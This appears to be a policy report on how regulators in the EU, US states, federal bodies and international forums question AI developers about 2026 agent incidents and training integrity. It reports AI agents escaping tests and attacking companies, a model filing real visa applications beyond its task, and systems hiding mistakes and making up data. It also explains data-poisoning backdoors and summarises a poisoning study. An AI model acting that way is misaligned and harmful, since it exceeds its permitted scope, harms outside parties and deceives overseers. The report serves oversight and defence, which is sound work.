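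Commission officials told reporters at the time that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission before their July disclosures. Virkkunen later said the Commission had learned of cases from the press, so these were presumably different ones. Both companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and made formal requests. Constantin, writing in The Next Web, takes this account from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and notes that The Next Web had not independently verified it.

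On Friday 6 November, the Commission sent both companies further questions about the number of incidents, their effects in Europe and the changes made since. Virkkunen told ECO that the incident reports had not given the Commission an overall view. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission also wanted information about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

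The question about monitoring concerns future incidents, while the others concern past ones. If a developer can no longer follow what its agents are doing, it may miss the next escape, and its count of previous ones may be too low. Virkkunen had complained in Lisbon that companies were sometimes unaware of their agents' actions. A useful answer would therefore state how many incidents the company found and explain how it searched for them, which records it checked and which it could not interpret.

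Bloomberg's unnamed sources say that the Commission approached both companies in October about the breaches and possible effects on organisations in the EU. The sources may have misdated the November questions, which covered the same subject. There may equally have been an earlier round, since dpa and Euronews had both reported requests to the two companies by mid-October. For the detailed questions, the November date is more reliable because Virkkunen gave it on the record.

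The French technology site KultureGeek reports in *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* that each company had received two requests and that the Commission had their replies on 24 November. If the date is right, the companies took at most 18 days to answer the second request, compared with the 30 days BIS would have allowed them.

### Does the Act cover internal testing?

The incidents happened during tests, and the Act largely excludes testing before release. Article 2(8), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, so it would be of little use to a developer that intends to sell its model. Article 2(8) is not limited to scientific research, and the Act's explanatory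 Recital 25, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, confirms that it covers research and testing aimed at a product.

Four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, take this to mean that the rules leave Europeans unprotected while developers test their models. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, rejected their view in The New Indian Express. He said the Commission can enforce the Act "starting from the testing phase" if a developer loses control in a way that affects the EU's internal market. An unnamed Commission official instead told Punto Informatico that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act begins to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. He said this had happened with Hugging Face.

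The two statements have the same practical result, and Article 2(8) offers little support for either. The exclusion ends when a company markets a model or puts it into service. Nothing in the article ends it when a model escapes from a test or harms a European company. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for trials that a developer deliberately conducts outside the laboratory to gather data. Agents that attack real companies have left the laboratory, but an accident fits that description poorly.

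The Commission has a better argument if the model was already on the market when the developer tested it, because the wording of Article 2(8) exempts only activities before release. A developer could reply that it had altered the model enough to make the test part of developing a new one. The answer would then depend on how the tested version differed from the one customers were using, so the Commission has good reason to ask which models were involved.

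Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that a company can bring an unreleased system within the Act by deploying it internally. On this reading, Article 2(8) exempts experiments, training and later refinement, but that exemption ends when the developer starts using the model, for example to write code for its own staff. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives this some support, because the exception it describes for models used in purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* also applies the rules to internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others.

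Apollo Research's argument is stronger for regular internal use than for the summer's incidents. A cybersecurity test is the kind of activity that Article 2(8) describes, and testing a model does not obviously put it into service. The Act also defines putting a system into service in terms of its use in the EU, so a US developer could object that it had used an unreleased model only in the US.

The Commission can also rely on the duties that come with a developer's released models. Article 55 requires the developer to assess and reduce systemic risks arising from development as well as from sale and use, which suggests that the Act covers at least some activity before release. Bloomberg's sources suggest this approach, saying that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then use the escape as evidence of poor risk management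 and would not have to show that the test itself was unlawful. A company could answer that Article 55 concerns risks from a particular model with systemic risk, and that an escape by another, unreleased model proves nothing about the one on sale.

By signing the Code, OpenAI and Anthropic also promised to report incidents throughout a model's life. A voluntary code cannot widen the scope of a law, so the promise does not settle the dispute. But it would be awkward for either company to argue now that what happens during testing does not concern the AI Office. The Commission must also take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine.

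The Commission has a stronger legal basis for requesting information than it would have for punishing the companies for the escapes. Both companies sell advanced models in the EU, and Article 91 entitles the Commission to the information it needs to judge whether they meet their duties for those models. Their methods of containing and monitoring agents are relevant to that judgement even if the Act exempts a particular test. Both companies have replied, so the Commission has not had to defend its interpretation in court, but they could still contest it if a fine follows.

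### Planned proceedings

On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By the spokesperson's account, the Commission had gone no further, although headlines in October had already announced an investigation. The Commission does not appear to have announced proceedings since Bloomberg's report.

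The Commission faces pressure both to hold back and to go further. Bloomberg expects a formal case to increase tensions with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target US companies. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from three AI policy organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain), joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where needed, with fines and removal from the market. Benifei doubts that the AI Office has enough staff for this. The office employs around 125 people, who also have to read the answers to the requests.

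## State laws, federal demands and voluntary questionnaires

The European Commission can fine a developer for refusing to answer its questions. The United States has no federal regulator with the same power over AI developers, so the questions there come from state governments, a consumer protection agency, a White House working group and individual senators. The UK government and the G7, a group of seven large democracies, have also questioned developers, but answering was voluntary.

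| Route | Who has to answer | What they have to provide | Who sees it | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers that train with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | Safety framework, report on each new model, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | The public sees the framework and model reports; a state office sees the rest | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
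| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | The public sees the framework; a state office sees the incident reports | Civil penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Federal Trade Commission demands, October 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Documents on incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy | The agency's staff, and possibly a court | Court order, then punishment for contempt |
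| Super Intelligence Force notice, October 2026 | All AI companies | Immediate notice of incidents, and correction | Federal officials | No stated penalty |
| Senators' letter, July 2024 | OpenAI | Answers on security, testing and staff contracts | The senators, and anyone else if either side publishes | Nothing, unless a committee issues a subpoena |
| UK request, 2023 | Leading AI companies | Safety policies in nine areas | The public | Nothing |
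| G7 reporting framework, since 2025 | Any organisation that volunteers | Answers to a standard questionnaire | The public | Nothing |

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Developers must count later rounds of training toward that total, a question BIS had left open.

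Most of the duties fall on large developers, which the act defines as those whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it:

- decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and reduces that risk;
- reviews those decisions before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
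- uses outside assessors;
- protects unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, by insiders as well as outsiders;
- identifies and responds to serious incidents;
- manages the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The framework must also describe the technical standards the company draws on, its internal governance and its reasons for future updates. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

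The item on model weights covers much of Biden's second question, but not who owns the weights or where the copies are. Because it mentions modification, it also touches on his first question, about the integrity of training. It clearly applies to someone who breaks in and alters the stored weights, but it may not apply to someone who plants corrupted examples in the training data, because the developer's own software then produces the bad weights in the ordinary way. The word "unreleased" is slightly ambiguous, but the sensible reading includes any weights the company has not published, even those of a model that customers can use only through the company's servers.

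California lets a developer choose its own protective measures and can penalise it for failing to follow them. This gives the company a reason to write cautiously, because a specific promise is easier to break than a general one. If it publishes that two employees must approve every copy of the weights, a single unapproved copy is a violation, but if it publishes that it "restricts access appropriately", the state's lawyers would have to argue about what is appropriate. The framework is also public, which gives the company a second reason to leave out detail.

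With each new model, a developer must publish a short report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user. A red-team finding that a model gives dangerous medical advice to one person at a time would probably not have to be in the summary.

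The act's most useful provision for early warning covers models that the public has not seen. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. California could learn of a problem before the EU's AI Office receives its first Model Report, though only from a summary of an assessment that the company designed.

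Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. For a company that barely qualifies as large, that is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The European maximum is 3 per cent of annual revenue, so it rises with revenue.

#### Incidents that California does not hear about

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The act recognises four kinds of incident: tampering with, access to or theft of model weights that leads to death or bodily injury; harm caused when a catastrophic risk materialises; loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury; and a model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls.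 Deception counts only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of an unreleased model, this definition would not require the developer to report the theft until someone was hurt. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are not known to have injured anyone, so OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if they had deceived OpenAI in a way that revealed a greater risk of catastrophe, and it is arguable at best that they did.

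On 18 November 2026, Newsom presented his advisers' recommendations for expanding incident reporting and for independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Under these proposals, the state would set baseline standards, whereas SB 53 leaves each company to write its own. The state could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, and could limit the use of AI to design its own successors without human input.

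Testing during training would show the state more than its present rules do, because it would involve someone outside the company before the model was finished. But the announcement presents these measures as recommended next steps, and it does not define the additional incidents that companies would have to report. If California removed the condition that someone be injured, it would learn of thefts and escapes that injured no one, but it would also have to decide which incidents were too minor to be worth reporting.

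### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law. Like that law, the act relies on a published framework and incident reports. A company that prepares one framework carefully should be able to use most of it in both states.

New York requires a large developer to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. Three days is seldom enough to find out why an AI agent misbehaved, so New York will tend to receive earlier but less complete reports. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

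In both states, the reporting deadline depends on what the company knows, so a developer that does not examine its agents' records has less to report. Virkkunen complained of the same weakness in Europe.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

On 14 October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena it uses to gather evidence before possible litigation. According to an unnamed source in Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers documents on security incidents, the companies' safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials. The source also said that the FTC planned to make top executives testify about their products and would later send demands to other AI organisations.

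Only that one source describes the length and contents of the demands, but an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI said it would engage constructively with the agency. Stanciuc found no statement from Anthropic.

The FTC's request for marketing materials fits its powers. The agency can act against unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, but it has no general power to supervise AI safety. If a company told customers that it tested its models in secure environments while its staff discussed escapes in internal messages, the FTC could compare the two sets of documents and allege deception. It could also ask how the company protected its model weights where the company had made claims about its security or a theft could harm customers. A question about sabotage of a model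 that nobody outside the company had used would be harder to fit into a consumer protection case.

These demands are the only US route that asks for documents. BIS asked companies for written answers and California asks for summaries, so in both cases the company chooses the words after the event. Incident logs and messages between employees record what people knew at the time, including doubts that a summary might omit. They also take much more work to read, and the agency's lawyers will need technical help to recognise the important ones.

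If a company ignores a civil investigative demand, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce it, because the agency cannot impose a fine itself. The company may first petition the agency to narrow or withdraw the demand. A company that defies the court risks punishment for contempt. This procedure is slower than the EU's, but it gives companies a stronger reason to be truthful, because they certify under oath that they have produced what the agency asked for, and lying under oath is a crime.

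### The Super Intelligence Force's notice

Five days before the FTC's demands, the Super Intelligence Force told all AI companies that they must report and fix incidents. An incident at Anthropic had just given it a reason to do so. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a model the company was testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed one application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said that the model had not compromised its systems.

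Anthropic told the State Department on Thursday 8 October and published a report the next day. The Force issued its notice that day too and named no penalty in it, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), which relays Axios's reporting. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes a later warning from the Force's leaders that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated.

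It is unclear what the notice legally requires. A White House working group cannot create a duty without a statute or regulation behind it, and neither Aydogan nor Stan mentions one. They also do not define an incident or say when the time for "immediate" notice begins. Anthropic reported to the State Department five months after the first visa application, but whether that counts as delay depends on when Anthropic found out.

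The Force's demand is nevertheless much broader than California's. Twenty incomplete visa applications prompted the federal notice, though they injured nobody and would be unlikely to qualify as a critical safety incident under California law. California's duty is precise and carries a penalty, but it does not cover most of the incidents of 2026. The Force's demand covers all of them, but a company could probably challenge it successfully in court.

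Few companies would want to ignore the Force, because doing so could bring them trouble on other matters. Its leaders include Andrew Ferguson, chair of the FTC, which can investigate AI developers, and Emil Michael, chief technology officer of the Pentagon, which could be a large customer.

Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the Force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October. Stan writes that this began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. The Force put Michael in charge of building a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions). According to the White House, the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The next day, three federal agencies, including NIST and the National Security Agency,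 published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training. Hoefer notes that these practices are voluntary.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that an earlier White House framework for advanced models included no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that a model caused before its release. The administration kept the framework secret, and even the companies it had consulted were relying partly on memory for what it said. Michael's system could inform officials of such incidents without informing the public, since accounts of his assignment don't mention publication.

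Michael told a conference on 4 November that the government would set out all the laws and regulations that apply to AI developers within "the next week or two", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. He gave public confidence as the reason, and said Congress might otherwise write a law that could kill the industry. Such a list would help show whether the Force believes an existing statute requires companies to report.

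If Michael's system becomes detailed enough, it could replace part of California's. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own incident reports if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent, even if that standard doesn't require companies to report anything to California. A national system could therefore spare companies duplicate reports, but the state might receive fewer reports itself.

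### The proposal to limit liability

The chairman of the FTC helps lead the Force, and the FTC is collecting evidence about incidents for possible lawsuits. A company's lawyers will therefore want it to say as little as possible when it reports an incident to the Force. The Force appears to have recognised this in November, but the accounts disagree about whom it intends to protect.

Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian report relaying Bloomberg, describes liability relief meant to encourage AI companies to report serious security incidents. An unnamed official told Bloomberg that the Force had urged government agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, with a possible extension. Officials thought the standards agencies use to decide whether to act might be outdated and might discourage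 companies from sharing important information. Bloomberg saw this as a shift, since the administration had previously threatened to use existing laws against companies with unsafe products.

*Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, draws on an official statement about the 12 November meeting and describes a narrower discussion. Members discussed how to encourage providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to disclose weaknesses and attacks without fear of legal consequences. Michael spoke separately about progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, also describes liability relief for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed.

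The second version is more credible. An administration statement supports it, and Geller quotes reasoning about organisations that until recently had reasonable protections. That reasoning fits the victim of an attack much better than the company whose model carried it out. Bloomberg's source may have been describing the same proposal loosely, or a wider one that the official statement left out.

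The difference matters for the questions in Biden's order. If the relief protects victims, a developer whose model weights were stolen using AI could benefit, so it would have less reason to hide the theft. It would get no relief if its own agents escaped and attacked another company. CNA notes that OpenAI and other developers often disclosed such escapes weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. Relief for victims would do little to make developers disclose escapes sooner, though the attacked company might come forward first.

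Even the wider version would offer limited protection, because a federal agency can decide not to bring its own case but cannot stop a state attorney general or an injured company from suing. Eight states sued OpenAI over the safety of its chatbot on the same day the FTC sent its demands. Congress would have to pass a law to provide broader protection. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December 2026.

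The wider version would also let a careless company report its failures and carry on, because the agency would have promised not to act on anything the company reported. A narrower promise would avoid this. The agency could agree not to use the report itself as evidence, or to reduce the penalty for a company that reported promptly, and still act on what it learned elsewhere. The published accounts do not show whether the Force considered such terms.

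The administration has a separate, voluntary agreement with the developers. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that six companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. None of these deadlines is for a report to the government, but auditors and board committees produce documents, which the FTC has shown it is prepared to demand.

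### Letters from Congress

Members of Congress can question a developer without relying on an AI statute. In July 2024 five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, sent OpenAI twelve questions. They asked what the company did to stop malicious actors or foreign adversaries from stealing its models, research or intellectual property. They also asked about independent testing before release, government access to the next model, and employment contracts that might keep staff from raising concerns.

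OpenAI replied within about ten days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also published a short statement repeating a promise to devote at least a fifth of the company's computing power to safety work. He said OpenAI was negotiating to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next model and had cancelled contract terms that barred former employees from criticising the company. His statement did not address theft. A public answer about theft could most easily have helped an attacker, but the senators also had fewer other ways to learn about it than about the other subjects they had raised.

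Recipients of a letter like this don't have to reply. Only a committee with subpoena power can compel an answer, and individual senators seldom control one. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened his own inquiry in 2026, belongs to the majority party, so a subpoena was at least a more realistic prospect for him than for Schatz and his mostly Democratic colleagues in a divided Congress. Congress is also less suited than an agency to receiving secrets, because its members may publish them.

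### The UK and G7 questionnaires

In the autumn of 2023, the UK government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the international summit it was hosting at Bletchley Park. It specified nine areas, including evaluations and red-teaming, security controls such as the protection of model weights, controls on training data, and the reporting of vulnerabilities. The request touched on all three of Biden's subjects, and the companies received it before he signed his order. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that responded.

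The government published its own guide to good practice at about the same time, so outsiders could measure the answers against it. Researchers led from the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence did this within days and found gaps in every company's policies. They could do it only because the answers were public and followed the same headings as the guide. Outsiders could not have graded the BIS survey that followed a few months later, because its answers were confidential.

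The researchers graded what each company had written, so a company with strong security and a reticent legal department would score worse than one with weaker security and a fuller policy. A low grade may reflect poor practice or only a short answer, and companies have good reasons to keep their answers short, especially about how they protect model weights.

The G7 turned the one-off request into a recurring one. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, opened a reporting framework based on the G7's 2023 code of conduct for advanced AI. Organisations fill in a common questionnaire and the OECD publishes the answers. One part covers how they identify and evaluate risks, including through red-teaming, and another covers risk management and information security. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI took part in the first round, as did many companies that do not train frontier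 models.

The framework is less informative about frontier developers because it covers such a broad group. Its questions have to be fairly general for both a telephone company and OpenAI to answer them, and neither the OECD nor the G7 can compel a company to answer a follow-up. The common format does let readers compare companies, and compare one company's answers over time. For example, a reader could ask why a developer described outside testing in one report but left it out of the next.

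A company is responsible for the answers it volunteers. The FTC can treat a false public statement about a product's safety as deceptive even if no law required the company to make it. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer can decline to fill in the G7 questionnaire without legal penalty, but if it publishes an answer, an American regulator may compare that answer with the company's internal documents.

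## Questions about the integrity of training

Unlike stealing a copy of a model's weights, sabotage changes the original model, which the developer then tests, sells and may use to build the next one. To give a good answer to Biden's question about the integrity of training, a developer has to know where someone could interfere and show what would stop them.

### What a saboteur can alter

Training data is the easiest target for outsiders, because they don't have to break into anything. Developers take much of the text for a model's first round of training from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text. That would be about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a widely used collection of training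 text. For later rounds, developers often get examples from contractors, and an attacker could join a contractor's staff, though researchers have studied that route less.

Code and settings are harder to reach from outside but easy for some employees to change. They include the program that runs training, the filters that remove unwanted data and the graders that score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. A small change to a grader can reward the wrong behaviour many thousands of times, and the change may look like an ordinary mistake.

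A saboteur could also tamper with the stored copies of the model. During a long run, software saves copies called checkpoints at intervals so that a crash does not waste weeks of work. Someone with permission to overwrite a checkpoint could replace it with a version they had retrained, and training would then continue from the altered copy.

AI agents working inside the developer can affect all of these, because they write code, prepare data and grade other models. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should be able to trace every use of a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, in generating data or grading. This is so that they can undo the effects if necessary, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. An agent could also do damage without planning sabotage. A New York Times report, republished by DT Next as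 *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, mentions OpenAI systems that hid their mistakes and made up data. If an agent did either while preparing training examples, the next model would learn from those examples.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

The most worrying result of tampering is a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does what the saboteur wanted. Testers who do not know the trigger see a normal model. If the trigger were ten random lower-case letters, trying all of the roughly 140 trillion possibilities at a million per second would take more than four years.

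This limits what a developer can prove with its red-team results. They may show that a model refuses dangerous requests in thousands of tests, but a model with a backdoor would also refuse them. To find out whether anyone has tampered with the model, a government has to ask how the developer made it as well as how it performed.

### The study of 250 documents

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested researchers' earlier assumption about data poisoning, the planting of harmful examples in training data. The assumption was that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data. If that percentage were 0.1, larger models would be safer, because 0.1 per cent of a huge dataset is an impractical amount of text to plant.

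The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all. The poisoned documents were meant to create a harmless backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish when given the trigger.

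The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled text, and by the end of training the rise exceeded 200.

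The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, a tiny share of what the models read:

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger and did about as well on standard tests as one trained on clean data.

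The study does not show that 250 web pages can corrupt a commercial model. Training its largest model took about 2 × 10^22 operations, roughly a five-hundredth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that makes an agent steal files in certain circumstances might need many more examples. Most importantly, Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first round of training survives the later rounds that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. They describe earlier research on whether backdoors survive as inconclusive.

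A government can most safely conclude that a large dataset does not protect a model by diluting poisoned data, and that conclusion changes which questions are worth asking.

### Why the percentage checked says little

A developer asked "What percentage of the data did you check?" could honestly answer 99 per cent and still have missed planted documents. If an attacker had planted 25,000 documents and the checks caught every one they examined, about 250 would remain. In a training set of 40 trillion tokens, all 25,000 would make up about 0.0001 per cent of the text, so the attacker would not need to control much of it.

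That example favours the developer, because real filters miss things. A filter that looks for spam or violent content may examine every document and still pass a poisoned one that looks harmless. The unchecked 1 per cent may also come from the least trustworthy sources. The percentage of data checked therefore matters less than what the check can recognise and which data it left out.

Officials would learn more by asking how many documents the developer caught when it tested its own defenses against poisoning. Staff could add 1,000 harmless marked documents to a copy of the data and count how many the filters removed. If 100 got through, officials would have a rough idea of what an attacker could achieve, though a capable attacker would disguise the documents better than the staff did.

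Officials should also ask who could alter each dataset between its collection and its use. Souly and colleagues point out that the defender has an advantage because the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first, and the developer can inspect the data and the finished model afterwards. The developer has this advantage only if it kept the data, or at least a reliable record of its contents.

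### Controls and the evidence for them

A useful answer describes a control for each kind of tampering and gives evidence that the control works, because a company may have a rule that its engineers routinely bypass.

| Tampering | Control | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Planted or altered data | Provenance records: where each dataset came from, who collected it and who changed it | Samples traced back to their source; results of tests with planted documents |
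| Altered code, graders or settings | Signed code and approval by two people | Number of changes that ran without both approvals, with the reasons |
| Replaced or edited checkpoints | A hash of every checkpoint, kept in a separate system | Records of the comparison made each time training resumed |
| Misuse of legitimate access | Logs that no one can edit, and few permanent permissions | Number of people and agents able to make changes; findings from log reviews |
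| Intrusion, or an agent breaking out | Isolated training environments | Results of simulated attacks, including the successful ones, and how long repairs took |

With signed code, an authorised person attaches a digital signature to a program, and the computers refuse to run any version without one. This stops an intruder from substituting a different program, but it does not stop an authorised employee from signing a bad one, so the developer also needs a second approver. If an AI agent wrote a change and a copy of the same model reviewed it, both might miss the same flaw, so the developer's answer should say which approvals came from humans.

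A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. If someone alters a single weight, the string changes. A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the checkpoint since the software calculated the hash, provided the saboteur could not replace the hash too. It does not reveal earlier problems, so a checkpoint from a run on poisoned data will still match its hash.

OpenAI has publicly described some of its controls since its agents broke into Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut back standing privileges (permissions that staff or software hold permanently) and was improving its collection of security logs. The company also aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern about a model's behaviour. Officials can check a specific target like this against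 the logs, unlike a general claim to monitor systems closely.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, says the company now trains frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI has its strongest models attack the barriers, and its *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that those attacks found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Singh's Reuters article, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, reports that two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, also found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. These findings make the company's account more believable than a claim that every test had gone well.

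OpenAI built the barriers mainly to contain models. They should also keep out some intruders, but they don't protect against data that someone poisoned before the developer brought it inside, or against an employee with authorized access. A developer that answers a question about training integrity only by describing its isolation measures omits two of the most likely ways to compromise training.

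### How directly the laws ask

Biden's order is the most explicit because it has separate questions about training and weights, and an answer about theft alone would not properly address both. In the Federal Register's restatement, only the training question specifies "sophisticated threats", so a company would have had to explain how it would stop a capable and patient attacker.

The Defense Production Act could also have supported the question, because it allows the president to require companies to keep records as well as hand them over. Most of the evidence in the table above is records, and a developer cannot recreate a missing log two years later.

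California's SB 53 covers a replaced checkpoint more clearly than poisoned data. The law would probably not require a developer to report a backdoor that it discovered before the backdoor hurt anyone.

The EU's AI Act is less direct, since its documentation and cybersecurity duties do not mention sabotage. The Model Report is the obvious place for signatories of the Code of Practice to explain how they prevent tampering. The Commission can also use Article 91 to ask specifically about data provenance or checkpoint hashes, and it would be wise to do so because the duties are so general.

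OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both the Californian and the European rules. The company applies the risk assessments described there to models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, to models in internal use. The assessments therefore do not cover models still in training, although that is when a saboteur would act.

### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed a document that could fill part of this gap. It said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI called the idea an "aspirational north star"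 and admitted that AI developers would struggle to match the rigour of those industries.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account. The safety case would cover how the developer trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Another employee would then look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent report, and the training team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. Auditors would get enough access to check the argument. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time, and the company would have a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem undermined the case.

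Several of these measures would also help against sabotage. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes storage that prevents anyone from editing an agent's records later, as well as manual reviews of datasets. A government would learn much more from the safety case and the dissent report together than from a list of policies, because it would see the strongest objection raised inside the company and the team's answer.

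The proposal leaves much of training integrity uncovered, though. It applies only to reinforcement learning, so it leaves out the first round of training, where poisoned web pages would enter. It also deals mainly with models that misbehave, not people who tamper with them. Neither 卜 nor The Indian Express mentions signed code, two-person approval of changes or hashed checkpoints. A training run could meet the guidelines, as these two sources describe them, even if an employee had planted a backdoor.

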